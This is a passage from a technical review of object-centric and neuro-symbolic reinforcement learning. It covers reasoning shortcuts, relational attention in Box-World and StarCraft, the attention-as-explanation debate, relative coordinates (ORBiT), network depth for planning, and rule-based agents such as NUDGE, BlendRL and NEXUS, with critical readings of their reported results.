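Some of the predicates GRAIL learned were wrong even though the agents scored reasonably well. In Kangaroo, `left_of_ladder` sometimes had a high value next to a ladder on a different platform. The value of `on_ladder` tended to be higher on the top platform regardless of which ladder it referred to, probably because reaching the top earns so much reward. Shindo and colleagues found that such errors typically occur when c is too small.

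Marconato and colleagues survey a closely related problem, the *reasoning shortcut*, in which a system reaches correct answers through its rules even though its symbols stand for the wrong things. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) formally defines a shortcut as a way of assigning concepts to inputs that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. Because the fit is optimal, predictions alone give little sign of the mismatch.

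Suppose a network has to learn to read handwritten digits, but its training data give only their sums. Images of 4 and 5 come with the answer 9, and images of 3 and 2 come with the answer 5. The network could get both sums right by reading the digits correctly, but also by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every wrong reading, because the first determines 5 and the remaining sums then determine the other digits.

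More training data does not always correct a network's perception errors. Suppose a self-driving car has the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and its training data contain only images and correct actions. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and vice versa will still always stop at the right time. Even a training set with every combination of lights and pedestrians cannot expose the error, because the rule treats the two symbols in the same way.

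This undermines the value of a readable rule. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will be that the light is red. The rule and the action are right, but the explanation is false. Reusing the symbols can also be dangerous. If engineers add a rule that lets ambulances cross a red light in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when pedestrians are in the road.

Game rules often allow fewer such errors. If `left_of` and `right_of` were fully swapped in Kangaroo, the player would walk away from the ladder and lose reward. Errors are most likely to persist through training when they reduce reward only slightly. Marconato and colleagues describe a task in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two items, so the agent may swap their symbols. The swap is harmless in that task but can cause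 errors when the agent reuses the symbols in another. Agents that learn their rules as well as their symbols can go wrong in more ways, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong symbol.

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols themselves in some of the training data. This is expensive, and in the worst case every combination of concepts needs labels. Vision-language models could supply labels cheaply, but they sometimes get basic visual concepts wrong. GRAIL's proxies are a variation on this idea, in which a language model defines each predicate instead of labelling individual images.

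Designers can also change the rules or add tasks so that a wrong symbol leads to a wrong answer. In the driving example, they could add the rule that red and green lights never appear together. Requiring the system to reconstruct the image from its symbols discourages it from using one symbol for two different things, but does not stop it from swapping two symbols. Another approach is to train five to ten perception networks that all solve the task, while encouraging them to use different symbols. Where the networks disagree, the training answers do not determine what the symbol means. The disagreement warns users about a shortcut but does not remove it.

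None of these remedies works reliably in realistic settings. Marconato and colleagues list four strategies tried on a driving dataset, including direct labelling, and none prevented every shortcut. GRAIL's predicates are at least easy to inspect, because each depends on only two numbers and a single heat map can show everything it means. The GRAIL researchers used such maps to spot the misplaced ladders. Few predicates outside simple spatial relations are this easy to check.

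### Object lists without rules

A list of objects might help an agent even if an ordinary neural network makes the decisions. In all eight games tested in the OCAtari experiments, networks given only the positions of moving objects did at least as well as networks given pixels.

Performance depends heavily on the network that processes the list of objects. *Efficient entity-based reinforcement learning* (Jankovics, Garcia Ortiz and Alonso, 2022) gave the same lists to a graph network, which passes information between objects, and to a slot-attention network, which does not. In a scene that required several steps of planning, the graph network averaged 438 points, compared with 190 for slot attention and 66 for a network using pixels. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the graph network reached about 7 after 5.5 million steps, while the other two both scored about −10. In two easier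 scenes, slot attention did much worse than the pixel network despite having the list of objects.

Object lists can also make shortcuts easier to learn. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained agents to a perfect score of 21 in Pong, then changed the opponent so that it stood still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. The agent with an object list dropped to −21, the worst possible score, while an agent using ordinary pixels dropped to about −4. Both had apparently learned to rely on the position of the opponent's paddle, which normally indicates where the ball is.

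A third agent received images with everything except the objects blacked out, and still scored 20. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its convolutional network, which processes neighbouring pixels together, gave more weight to the ball because the ball touches the agent's paddle. If so, the spatial layout of the image helped in a way that a list of coordinates could not. Even with masked images, scores still dropped sharply when the rules of other games changed.

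A study of robot arms tested objects that a network had found for itself. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, compared SAVi, a version of slot attention for video, with two networks that represent the whole image at once, R3M and DINO. The robots learned by imitating 2,000 expert demonstrations per task instead of by reinforcement learning. The first task was to push a red cube to a target among other objects, and these were the success rates:

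| Change from training | SAVi | R3M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 88% |
| New colours for the other objects | 55% | 26% |
| New background colours | 60% | 70% |
| New sizes for the other objects | 56% | 76% |

SAVi did far better when the other objects had new colours, presumably because it kept them in separate slots from the cube. With new sizes, its success rate fell by about as much as R3M's, and R3M remained ahead in three of the four conditions. DINO never succeeded. In a harder task, picking up the cube and holding it at a set position, SAVi succeeded 56% of the time, while R3M and DINO never did. All three failed to put the cube in a bin.

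Chapin and colleagues take this as support for object-centric representations. However, they trained SAVi on images from these same tasks, whereas they used R3M and DINO as trained on other data, without adapting them. SAVi's advantage in the picking task could come from its slots, from its training on these scenes, or from both.

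## Relations built into the neural network

Jankovics and colleagues' results suggest that an object list is more useful when the network passes information between the objects. That points to keeping the neural network but making it apply the same function to every pair of objects, a milder proposal than using symbolic rules.

### Self-attention as a relation

Neural networks usually represent relations between objects with *self-attention*, the central operation of the transformer networks behind today's language models. Suppose a vector e_i, a list of numbers, describes each object i. The simplest relational design would compute some function of e_i and e_j for every partner j and add up the results. With many objects, the irrelevant partners could obscure the one that matters, so the network must also weight each partner by its relevance to i.

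Self-attention computes these weights with learned matrices that are the same for all objects:

q_i = W_Q e_i, k_i = W_K e_i, v_i = W_V e_i

The *query* q_i encodes what would be relevant to object i, the *key* k_i encodes what other objects' queries can match, and the *value* v_i holds the information that object i contributes. The match between object i and object j is the dot product q_i · k_j, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. An exponential turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1, and the weights then mix the values:

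w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

a_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j

Here d is the number of entries in a query. Longer vectors tend to have larger dot products, and dividing by √d keeps the larger values from putting nearly all the weight on one object.

Suppose a game contains a red key that opens a red lock. (Game keys are unrelated to key vectors.) If d is 64 and the red key's query has a dot product of 24 with the red lock and 0 with each of three other objects, the scaled matches are 3, 0, 0 and 0. The red lock gets a weight of 0.87 and the others get 0.04 each, so a_i mostly contains information about the red lock. A small network, again the same for every object, processes a_i, and its output is added to the red key's original vector. This whole step is called an *attention block*.

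Substituting the definitions into the dot product gives q_i · k_j = e_iᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)e_j, so a single matrix scores every pair. Its role is similar to that of a predicate such as `opens(X, Y)`, but it has no name and the score can be any real number.

Sharing this matrix across pairs should help the network handle new combinations. If the matrix has come to measure whether two colours are the same, it will also match a purple key to a purple lock, even if the two never occurred together in training. The match also does not depend on distance, unless the network learns to use it. A convolutional layer combines neighbouring cells with weights that depend on their offset, so it may have to learn the same match separately for a lock three cells to the left and a lock two cells up. Self-attention makes the general solution possible, but training could still produce a network that treats each colour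 as a special case.

Longer chains need more than one block. Suppose the agent holds a green key, the green-locked box contains a blue key, and the blue-locked box contains a gem. One block can add to the green-locked box's vector the information that the key inside opens the box with the gem. The next block can add this information to the green key's vector. If the blocks share their weights, repeating them applies the same operation further along the chain.

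### Box-World and StarCraft

*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 paper from DeepMind, tested this idea on a puzzle called Box-World. The agent moves around a room of 12 × 12 pixels containing a loose key and several locked boxes. Each box is two pixels wide. One pixel shows the colour of the lock and the other shows the contents, usually another key. A key works only once. Only one sequence of boxes leads to the gem, and opening a box on any other branch ends the level. The agent earns 10 points for the gem and 1 for each correct box, and loses 1 for a wrong box.

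A small convolutional network processed the image, and each cell of its output, tagged with its coordinates, served as an entity. The agent received no list of objects. The control agent was the same except that it had additional convolutional layers in place of the attention blocks.

During training, the gem was at most four boxes away. The relational agent solved more than 98% of levels, and the control agent solved fewer than 75%. The relational agent needed only one attention block when the wrong branches were one box long, but it needed more when they were three boxes long. This is expected if each block extends the chain.

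The researchers then tested both agents without further training:

| Test levels | Relational agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 boxes to the gem | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| 10 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| New key-lock combinations | 97% | 13% |

These zero-shot gains are large, and the two agents differed only in the part under test. However, the "new" combinations had already appeared on wrong branches during training, and were new only as steps towards the gem. Box-World was also designed to require the comparisons that attention makes easy.

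StarCraft II provides a test that was not built around the method. The same paper trained both kinds of agent on seven mini-games, each of which isolates one part of the full game:

| Mini-game | Relational agent | Control agent | Human grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to Beacon | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| Collect Mineral Shards | 196 | 187 | 177 |
| Find and Defeat Zerglings | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| Defeat Roaches | 303 | 295 | 215 |
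| Defeat Zerglings and Banelings | 736 | 602 | 727 |
| Collect Minerals and Gas | 4,906 | 5,055 | 7,566 |
| Build Marines | 123 | 120 | 133 |

The relational agent beat the grandmaster in four games, the headline result, but it clearly outscored the control agent in only one, Defeat Zerglings and Banelings. The control agent won Collect Minerals and Gas, although the paper's text describes the relational agent as equal or better in every game. Both agents scored far higher than earlier ones, whose best score in Defeat Zerglings and Banelings was 125. The researchers attributed this to several causes, including a better learning algorithm, better tuning and longer training, which the control agent also had.

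The transfer test in StarCraft was inconclusive. Agents that had learned to collect minerals with two marines had to do it with five. The best relational agent did better than the best control agent, but results varied greatly between training runs, and the advantage shrank in larger networks.

### Do attention maps explain behaviour?

*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes its agents' solutions as interpretable, mainly because of maps of the attention weights. In Box-World, one set of weights linked each key mostly to the locks it could open, and another mostly to the agent. To check whether this pattern only reflected keys and locks having the same colour, the researchers repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes in place of colours. The weights still linked keys to the right locks and locks to the right keys.

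A high attention weight from a key to its lock may not explain why the agent goes to that lock. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this kind of inference for networks that classify text. They argued that if attention weights explain a decision, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing them should change the decision.

Neither held reliably. One standard measure of a word's importance is based on how the output responds to small changes in that word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between this measure and attention was only about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. One network gave a review a score of 0.01, meaning strongly negative, with much of its attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed different attention weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01.

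Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substituted weights. The part of the network that computes attention weights is trained together with the rest, so replacing the weights by hand, separately for each review, does not show that any trained network would produce the substitutes. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that a decision can have more than one valid explanation.

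For a fairer test, they trained a whole second network to give the same predictions as the original while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This worked, though the weights could not differ as much as the hand-made ones. They then gave each network's weights to a simpler classifier that processes words one at a time. On film reviews, the classifier's F1 score was 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with the second network's weights. The original weights therefore carried information about which words matter, even though another network could reach the same predictions with different weights.

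Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a *faithful* one, which reflects how the network reached its decision. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) also cast doubt on the practical value of attention maps. It considered only tasks where attention agrees well with measures of importance, and its experiments with people still found that the maps did not work as explanations. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon.

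These experiments used text classifiers, mostly recurrent networks, in which each word's vector already contains information about its neighbours. The correlations were much higher in simpler networks that do not mix information between words before the attention step. Similarly, in Box-World agents with several attention blocks, the vector at a key's position contains information about other objects after the first block, so a large weight on that position does not show that the key itself mattered.

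By this standard, the Box-World maps are plausible explanations, but their faithfulness is untested. An obvious test would be to block the attention between a key and its lock and check whether the agent then goes to the wrong box, but the paper does not report such an experiment. The maps do give researchers a specific hypothesis to test, which is more than they would get from the raw weights of a convolutional network.

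### Positions relative to the player

Self-attention can compare any two objects, but it still has to learn from the coordinates it receives. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, show how much those coordinates matter. In the Atari game Asterix, the player collects objects such as cauldrons. A cauldron at (1, 5) is five units to the right of a player at (1, 0), and a cauldron at (3, 9) is five units to the right of a player at (3, 4). The correct move is the same in both cases, but an agent that receives absolute positions gets different numbers and may have to learn the move twice.

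Their method, Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor (ORCA), expresses everything relative to one chosen object, the anchor:

relative position of i = R (p_i − p_anchor)

relative velocity of i = R (v_i − v_anchor)

The rotation R aligns the axes with the anchor's heading. In both Asterix scenes, the cauldron's relative position is (0, 5).

Shifting the whole scene by b leaves relative positions unchanged, because (p_i + b) − (p_anchor + b) = p_i − p_anchor. Rotating the whole scene by G changes the difference in position to G(p_i − p_anchor), but it also turns the anchor's heading, which changes R to RG⁻¹. The relative position is then RG⁻¹G(p_i − p_anchor) = R(p_i − p_anchor), the same as before. An agent with this input must therefore respond identically to a scene and to any shifted or rotated copy of it. The input also preserves the relations between other objects, because subtracting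 the relative positions of two objects gives the offset between them.

The researchers combined ORCA with a transformer of three attention blocks to make ORBiT. They compared it with an identical transformer given absolute positions, a plain network given each kind of list, and a convolutional network given pixels. Each agent trained five times on each of 13 Atari games. The scores below are averages of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play is 0 and a reference human is 1. Losses are the shares of their scores that agents lost in HackAtari's altered versions of ten games and when the picture shifted on the screen.

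| Agent | Score | Loss in altered games | Loss after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, absolute positions | 0.54 | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer, relative positions (ORBiT) | 1.10 | 4% | about 1% |
| Plain network, absolute positions | 0.62 | 62% | 44% |
| Plain network, relative positions | 0.77 | 7% | 5% |
| Convolutional network, pixels | 0.69 | 7% | 88% |

With absolute positions, both agents that received object lists did worse than the agent that received pixels, and attention did not help. The OCAtari experiments found no such disadvantage for object lists, so this result may depend on the games and the network. Relative positions greatly improved both kinds of network. The comparison isolates their effect, which the experiments with the 2016 prototype could not do.

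ORBiT's mean score was higher than the pixel agent's in only four of the 13 games and lower in eight. Its lead in the averages comes from wide margins in games such as Gopher (7,985 to 1,149) and Tennis (18 to −6). Even the plain network with relative positions had a higher mean than ORBiT in eight games. In Pong, ORBiT scored 13, while the same transformer with absolute positions scored 18, perhaps because ORCA discards the player's own position on the screen.

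ORBiT's small loss in altered games also needs careful interpretation. The pixel agent lost only 7%, so relative positions mostly removed a weakness that absolute positions had introduced. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, one alteration stops all the cars. The transformer with absolute positions fell from 31 points to 8, while ORBiT and the pixel agent both stayed at 32. The pixel agent also had a higher mean score than ORBiT in six of the ten altered games. In Ms. Pac-Man, a change to the second level cut ORBiT's score from 2,449 to 214.

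The effects were larger in two other environments. In simulated table football with the ball as the anchor, the transformer with absolute positions scored 73 of the 50,000 goals in its matches against ORBiT. In a chasing game called Tag, ORBiT caught its target 22.4 times per episode, compared with 1.8 for absolute positions. After training with five distracting objects, ORBiT did equally well with zero to ten.

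The Tag results also show that the choice of anchor is crucial. ORBiT still made 20.7 catches with the target as the anchor instead of the player, but only 1.4 with a fixed landmark and 0.7 with a randomly moving distractor. The proof of invariance holds for any anchor, so invariance alone cannot explain the improvement. The agent also needs the positions in a form that helps it choose its next move.

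Someone has to choose that anchor by hand for each game, and it must be present and detectable at all times. The anchors in the Atari and table football experiments have no heading, so those experiments test only shifts. Only Tag tests rotation. All the experiments were two-dimensional and assumed perfect object detection.

Derstroff and colleagues also did not compare ORCA with a scene graph, which would give the network the offset between every pair of objects without needing an anchor. They argue that a graph takes more computation because its number of links grows with the square of the number of objects. But self-attention also compares every pair, so the difference may be smaller than they suggest, and a scene graph would be worth testing against ORCA.

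### How deep a relational network needs to be

The Box-World agent handled chains of ten boxes after training on chains of four, but this does not show that it could handle a hundred. In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) studied how large a relational network must be to solve a given task. They describe a network by its *depth*, the number of layers, and its *breadth*, the largest number of objects it represents jointly. In logic, breadth corresponds to the number of variables in a formula, and depth to how deeply phrases such as "there is an X such that" or "for every X" are nested.

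Their analysis works backwards from the goal. To clear block A, the agent must remove the block on top of it, which first requires clearing that block, and so on up the tower. A network can work back one step per layer, so the depth it needs grows with the height of the tower. The breadth it needs depends on how many conditions the agent must preserve while achieving the next one. In the blocks world this number is 1 however many blocks there are, so a fixed breadth is enough.

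Mao and colleagues classified six standard planning tasks by the breadth and depth they need when the goal is a single fact. Five need only a fixed breadth. The exception is Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, where a wrong push can make it unsolvable. Of the five, only Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, also needs only a fixed depth. For most tasks, a network with a fixed number of layers should therefore do well up to some problem size and then get worse.

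They tested this prediction by training networks on problems with up to ten objects. In a delivery task, the agent had to find routes between cities. A network with three layers succeeded every time with ten cities, but only 30% of the time with 30 cities and 23% with 50. A network that used more layers for larger maps, reaching 11 layers for 50 cities, always succeeded.

In the blocks world, both kinds of network had a 100% success rate at clearing the target block, because taking blocks off at random eventually works. But with 50 blocks, the fixed network took 15.7 moves on average and the growing one took 3.5.

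Depth can sometimes grow more slowly than the chain. Suppose each point on a map starts with a list of its direct neighbours. The next layer can add the neighbours' lists to it, so that it covers two steps. Repeating this covers four steps, then eight. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length can determine whether two points on a map of any size are connected. No fixed depth can do this for maps of every size, unless some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are false. They estimate that 32 layers are enough for 128 points, and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion.

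The doubling trick requires unlinked points to exchange information. Self-attention allows this, but many graph networks pass messages only along links. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that the depth or width of such networks must grow much faster, as a power of the graph's size.

All these results concern what a network could compute with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites experiments in which transformers had more difficulty learning the connectivity task as the graphs grew.

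Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, ask when a transformer trained on short plans can check longer ones involving more objects. It can provably learn to do so if every action changes each fact that it is supposed to change. For example, a ball can then enter a bag only if it is outside, so entries and exits alternate, and the network can work out whether the ball is inside by counting them. If the plan may include "put the ball in" when the ball is already there, counting fails, and the network has to find the last action that affected the ball. For some such tasks, the theory predicts that transformers will not generalise to longer plans, and the researchers' experiments support this.

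Some relational networks fail on much smaller problems. Chen (2025), in *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C₂ Features for Planning*, gives an example with two objects, a and b, and one relation, q. The goal is to make q(a, b) and q(b, a) true. In one starting state they already are. In the other, only q(a, a) and q(b, b) are true, so the agent needs two actions. In a widely used type of graph network, each object adds up messages from the facts that mention it. Each object appears once in first place and once in second place in both states, so the messages are identical. Chen trained the network on these two states, whose correct answers are 0 and 2, and its error never fell below what it would get by answering 1 to both.

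Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026) solve this problem in *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* by labelling each goal fact in the input as already true or not yet true, which gives Chen's two states different encodings. They trained graph networks by reinforcement learning on small planning problems and tested them on much larger ones. In the blocks world, they trained the system on at most 20 blocks and tested it on up to 488, and it solved all 90 test problems. Across ten types of task, it solved 668 of 900 problems, compared with 586 for LAMA, a strong conventional planner that does not learn.

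As the theory suggests, Sokoban remained difficult. The system solved 13 of 90 problems, while LAMA solved 44. The system solved none of the 90 problems in Floortile, where robots paint a floor and can easily reach a dead end.

These results came from combining the network with a search. Before each decision, the search looks several moves ahead and keeps only states that contain something new, and the network then chooses among them. A graph network that chose single actions without this search solved 519 problems, fewer than LAMA. The search relies on a hand-written symbolic description of every action's preconditions and effects.

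## Policies made of logical rules, alone and with neural networks

People can read and correct logical rules, unlike the unnamed relations inside an attention network, but rules are harder to train. A neural network learns through small adjustments to numbers, which isn't possible with a rule that either includes a condition or leaves it out. *Differentiable inductive logic programming* makes rules trainable in the same way as a network by writing out many candidate rules in advance and giving each an adjustable weight. Jiang and Luo applied the method to reinforcement learning in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*.

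### One step of soft reasoning

Soft reasoning applies rules in the usual way, but to truth values between 0 and 1 instead of definite facts. Here are two weighted rules for Seaquest, adapted from an example by Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*:

`0.73: up ← is_empty(oxygen)`

`0.42: up ← above(diver, agent) ∧ visible(diver)`

Suppose the valuation functions return 0.5 for `is_empty`, 0.9 for `above` and 0.8 for `visible`. The program computes "and" by multiplying, so the conditions of the oxygen rule hold to degree 0.5 and those of the diver rule to degree 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.365 and 0.302. Either rule is reason enough to go up, so the program combines them with a soft "or":

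a + b − ab = 0.365 + 0.302 − 0.110 = 0.557

Training is possible because a small change to either weight changes this result. Adding 0.01 to the oxygen rule's weight raises the result by about 0.0035, and adding 0.01 to the diver rule's weight raises it by about 0.0046. If going up turns out better than expected, training increases both weights, but it increases the diver rule's weight more because that rule's conditions held more strongly.

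The program then repeats the step with the new values as facts, so that one rule's conclusion can serve as another's condition. (The soft "or" differs between systems. Shindo and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the maximum, which would give about 0.365 here, so two weak reasons to go up count for little more than the stronger one.)

Finally, Jiang and Luo turn the values into action probabilities by first adding up the values of all the actions. If the total is at least 1, each action's probability is its value divided by the total. Otherwise, the program divides the difference between 1 and the total equally among the actions. For example, if the agent can go up, left or right, with values of 0.557, 0.2 and 0, each action gets an extra 0.081, and the probabilities are 0.638, 0.281 and 0.081.

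This detail makes the result easier to read. With the method above, the agent can act decisively only if the right rules have weights near 1, and such rules read almost like ordinary logic. If only the shares counted, an agent could act decisively with values of 0.02 and 0.0001, and training would not push any weight to 1. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) goes further by training a policy that translates directly into a logic program.

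### Tests with more blocks and new starting points

Jiang and Luo tested their agent on three block tasks and on a small grid where it must reach a goal without walking off a cliff. Success earns 1, each step before that costs 0.02, and falling off the cliff costs 1. The agents always trained from the same starting position. The comparison network received exact positions rather than an image, so perception cannot explain the differences. These are some of the average returns:

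| Task | Change from training | Rules | Neural network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack four blocks | None | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Unstack four blocks | Top two swapped | 0.936 | −0.940 | 0.940 |
| Unstack four blocks | Seven blocks | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Stack four blocks | Seven blocks | 0.828 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Cliff with wind | None | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.769 |
| Cliff with wind | Start at top right | 0.834 | 0.919 | 0.920 |
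| Cliff with wind | Larger grid (7 × 7) | 0.506 | −1.161 | 0.716 |

The rules worked well with seven blocks, while the network never finished the task. But a network that always starts from the same arrangement in training can succeed there by memorising a single route. The experiment shows that rules can generalise from very little variety, but it does not show that a network with more varied training would fail.

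Results on the cliff task suggest that variety in training matters. Without wind, the network failed from all three new starting positions, but it beat the rules from all three when wind gave the agent a 10% chance of moving down whatever it did. The wind may have helped by taking the network to more parts of the grid during training. The network still failed on larger grids, where the rules did much better, though far from perfectly.

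The rules learned for stacking are useful to read but not fully interpretable. Four of the five define predicates that the agent invented, called `pred1` to `pred4`, and Jiang and Luo found no meaningful interpretation for `pred1`. Together, the rules form a sensible policy, which is to move single blocks from the floor onto a column of at least two blocks. But every block starts on the floor, so there is no such column at first and the agent has to move at random. Only 12 of its 25 possible actions put one block on another, so it wastes about one move on average, which lowers its return by 0.02. That accounts for most of the gap between its return of 0.910 on the training task and the best possible 0.940. A person can find this flaw by reading the rules and fix it by adding another rule.

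### The cost of candidate rules

Someone has to decide which rules the agent can consider. Jiang and Luo used templates that specify how many arguments a predicate takes, how many extra variables its rule may contain, and whether the rule may use invented predicates. They used the same templates for invented predicates in every task, but searched for a suitable action template for each task.

The number of candidate rules grows quickly. In the stacking task, a rule for `move(X, Y)` can use X, Y and one extra variable. The researchers supplied `on`, `top` and `isFloor`, and the agent could invent two one-place and two two-place predicates. These predicates and variables give 39 possible conditions, which can form 741 rules with two conditions or 9,139 with three. For each rule, the program also has to consider all 125 ways of filling its three variables with the four blocks and the floor.

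NUDGE, the method that Delfosse and colleagues used for the GetOut agent, narrows the search for rules by first training an ordinary neural agent and then using it to pick out promising ones. It adds a step to distillation by then training the rules' weights through reinforcement learning in the game. People must still supply the predicates.

Delfosse and colleagues report that NUDGE agents can compete with neural agents and either adapt automatically to changes in the environment or are easy to modify. Only automatic adaptation is zero-shot transfer, because modification depends on a person who notices the change and knows which rule to edit.

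### Rules for a joystick

Block tasks suit rules because a single action, such as moving block d onto block c, achieves something on its own. In an Atari game, an action is a brief joystick push or button press, and a useful manoeuvre takes many of them.

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) includes a 16-rule NUDGE policy for Seaquest that shows the problem. The rule for firing right requires a visible enemy to the right at the same depth, and a submarine that faces right. Firing left needs a mirror-image rule. Four more rules line up the shot, four avoid enemies and missiles, four approach divers and two go to the surface. Even so, the rules for dodging an enemy upwards and downwards have identical conditions, so they give no reason to prefer one direction. No rule records that the agent has decided to surface and should keep going.

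Researchers have mainly responded by either handing control to a neural network when quick reactions matter or using the rules to choose among larger units of behaviour.

### BlendRL: sharing control

BlendRL runs a rule policy on a list of objects and a neural policy on pixels, and mixes their action probabilities:

π = β · π_neural + (1 − β) · π_logic

If β is 0.8, and the network gives punching a probability of 0.9 while the rules give it 0, the agent punches with probability 0.72. A second set of weighted rules usually sets β. In Kangaroo, these rules give more weight to the network when a monkey or a coconut is close by, and to the logic policy when nothing is around. All the weights are trained together. A small bonus for intermediate values of β encourages the agent to keep using both policies.

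Shindo and colleagues trained agents on Kangaroo, Seaquest and Donkey Kong, a game in which the player climbs towards a princess while avoiding barrels. They compared these agents with neural agents trained using DQN and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method.

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE (rules only) | 3,058 | 64 | 122 |
| PPO | 790 | 837 | 2,080 |
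| DQN | 2,696 | 2,794 | 253 |
| BlendRL | 12,619 | 4,204 | 3,541 |
| Human | 2,739 | 4,425 | 7,320 |

BlendRL beat every other agent in all three games. The comparison with NUDGE is less informative than it looks, because both agents used the same rules, and the researchers had deliberately left out punching, shooting and jumping over barrels to test whether BlendRL's network could fill such gaps. It did, but NUDGE had no rule for shooting when it scored 64 points in Seaquest. The missing rules were probably not the only problem, because Emunds and colleagues later reported a similarly poor score of 47 for NUDGE with a policy that includes firing.

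The size of BlendRL's lead is also uncertain. Emunds and colleagues tested BlendRL in a rewritten version of the games, where it scored 1,956 in Kangaroo and 2,139 in Seaquest, far below its original scores.

Shindo and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to translate rules from English into logic. They credit it with generating the rules, which is supposed to remove the need for an expert, but people still supplied the strategy, because the prompts already contained rules such as going up if the player is on the ladder and at the same level as it. GPT-4o always succeeded at the translation when the prompt included five good examples of the format, or even three bad ones, and never succeeded without examples.

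The researchers also hid each object from the trained agents with a probability of 10% to 50%. Performance fell significantly, partly because the agent could hand control to its logic policy when an unseen enemy was nearby.

### NEXUS: choosing among skills

Emunds and colleagues propose NEXUS, a system in which only neural networks choose the game actions. Each network learns one *skill*, such as fighting enemies, and a *meta-policy* chooses at every step which skill to use.

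Each skill has its own reward. In Seaquest, the rescue skill earns reward for collecting divers, the surfacing skill for refilling oxygen, and the fighting skill for increasing the score without losing a life. All the skills learn from every step of play, whichever one is in control. For example, if the agent picks up a diver while fighting, the rescue skill learns from it.

The researchers compare three versions of the meta-policy. The neural version learns a Q-value for each skill from the game's score and picks the highest. The symbolic version follows fixed rules, which for Seaquest are:

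1. If oxygen is low or the submarine is full of divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The mixed version uses rules to determine which skills are allowed, then chooses among them using learned Q-values. The rules always allow fighting, and they allow rescuing when a diver is available and surfacing when oxygen is low or the submarine is full.

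All agents in the next table received lists of objects. NEXUS builds on PQN, a faster variant of DQN. "Level completed" measures progress towards the child in Kangaroo, and values above 100% presumably mean the agent went on to another level. The researchers removed all enemies and other threats from the simplified games, which the agents had not trained on.

| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Divers, simplified game | Kangaroo score | Level completed | Level completed, simplified game |
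|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 550 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 950 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 1,889 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 41.0 | 1,030 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 909 | 86% | 72% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 1,522 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 55.6 | 1,956 | 102% | 118% |

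Every version of NEXUS did better than PPO and PQN at the games' stated goals. Ordinary agents tend to focus on whatever earns points, such as shooting sharks, and neglect the divers. But BlendRL did better than NEXUS at these goals in both games, with and without threats, and even NUDGE did better in Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute the older systems' advantage to their detailed hand-written logic, and present NEXUS as a way to get shorter rules with less manual work.

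In Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, NEXUS learned all five skills that GPT-4o had proposed, whereas PQN learned only some. Removing the need to drink did not hurt any version of NEXUS. Another test made 10% of object detections fail and added noise to the measurements. In Seaquest, all agents lost much of their score if the noise appeared only after training, but NEXUS lost little if it had also trained with noise. In Kangaroo, noise oddly improved the results.

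### Rules or extra knowledge?

The neural version of NEXUS has the separate skills and their rewards, which came from the game manual, GPT-4o and the researchers, but it has no rules. Comparing it with PQN shows what the skills add, and comparing it with the symbolic version shows what the rules add.

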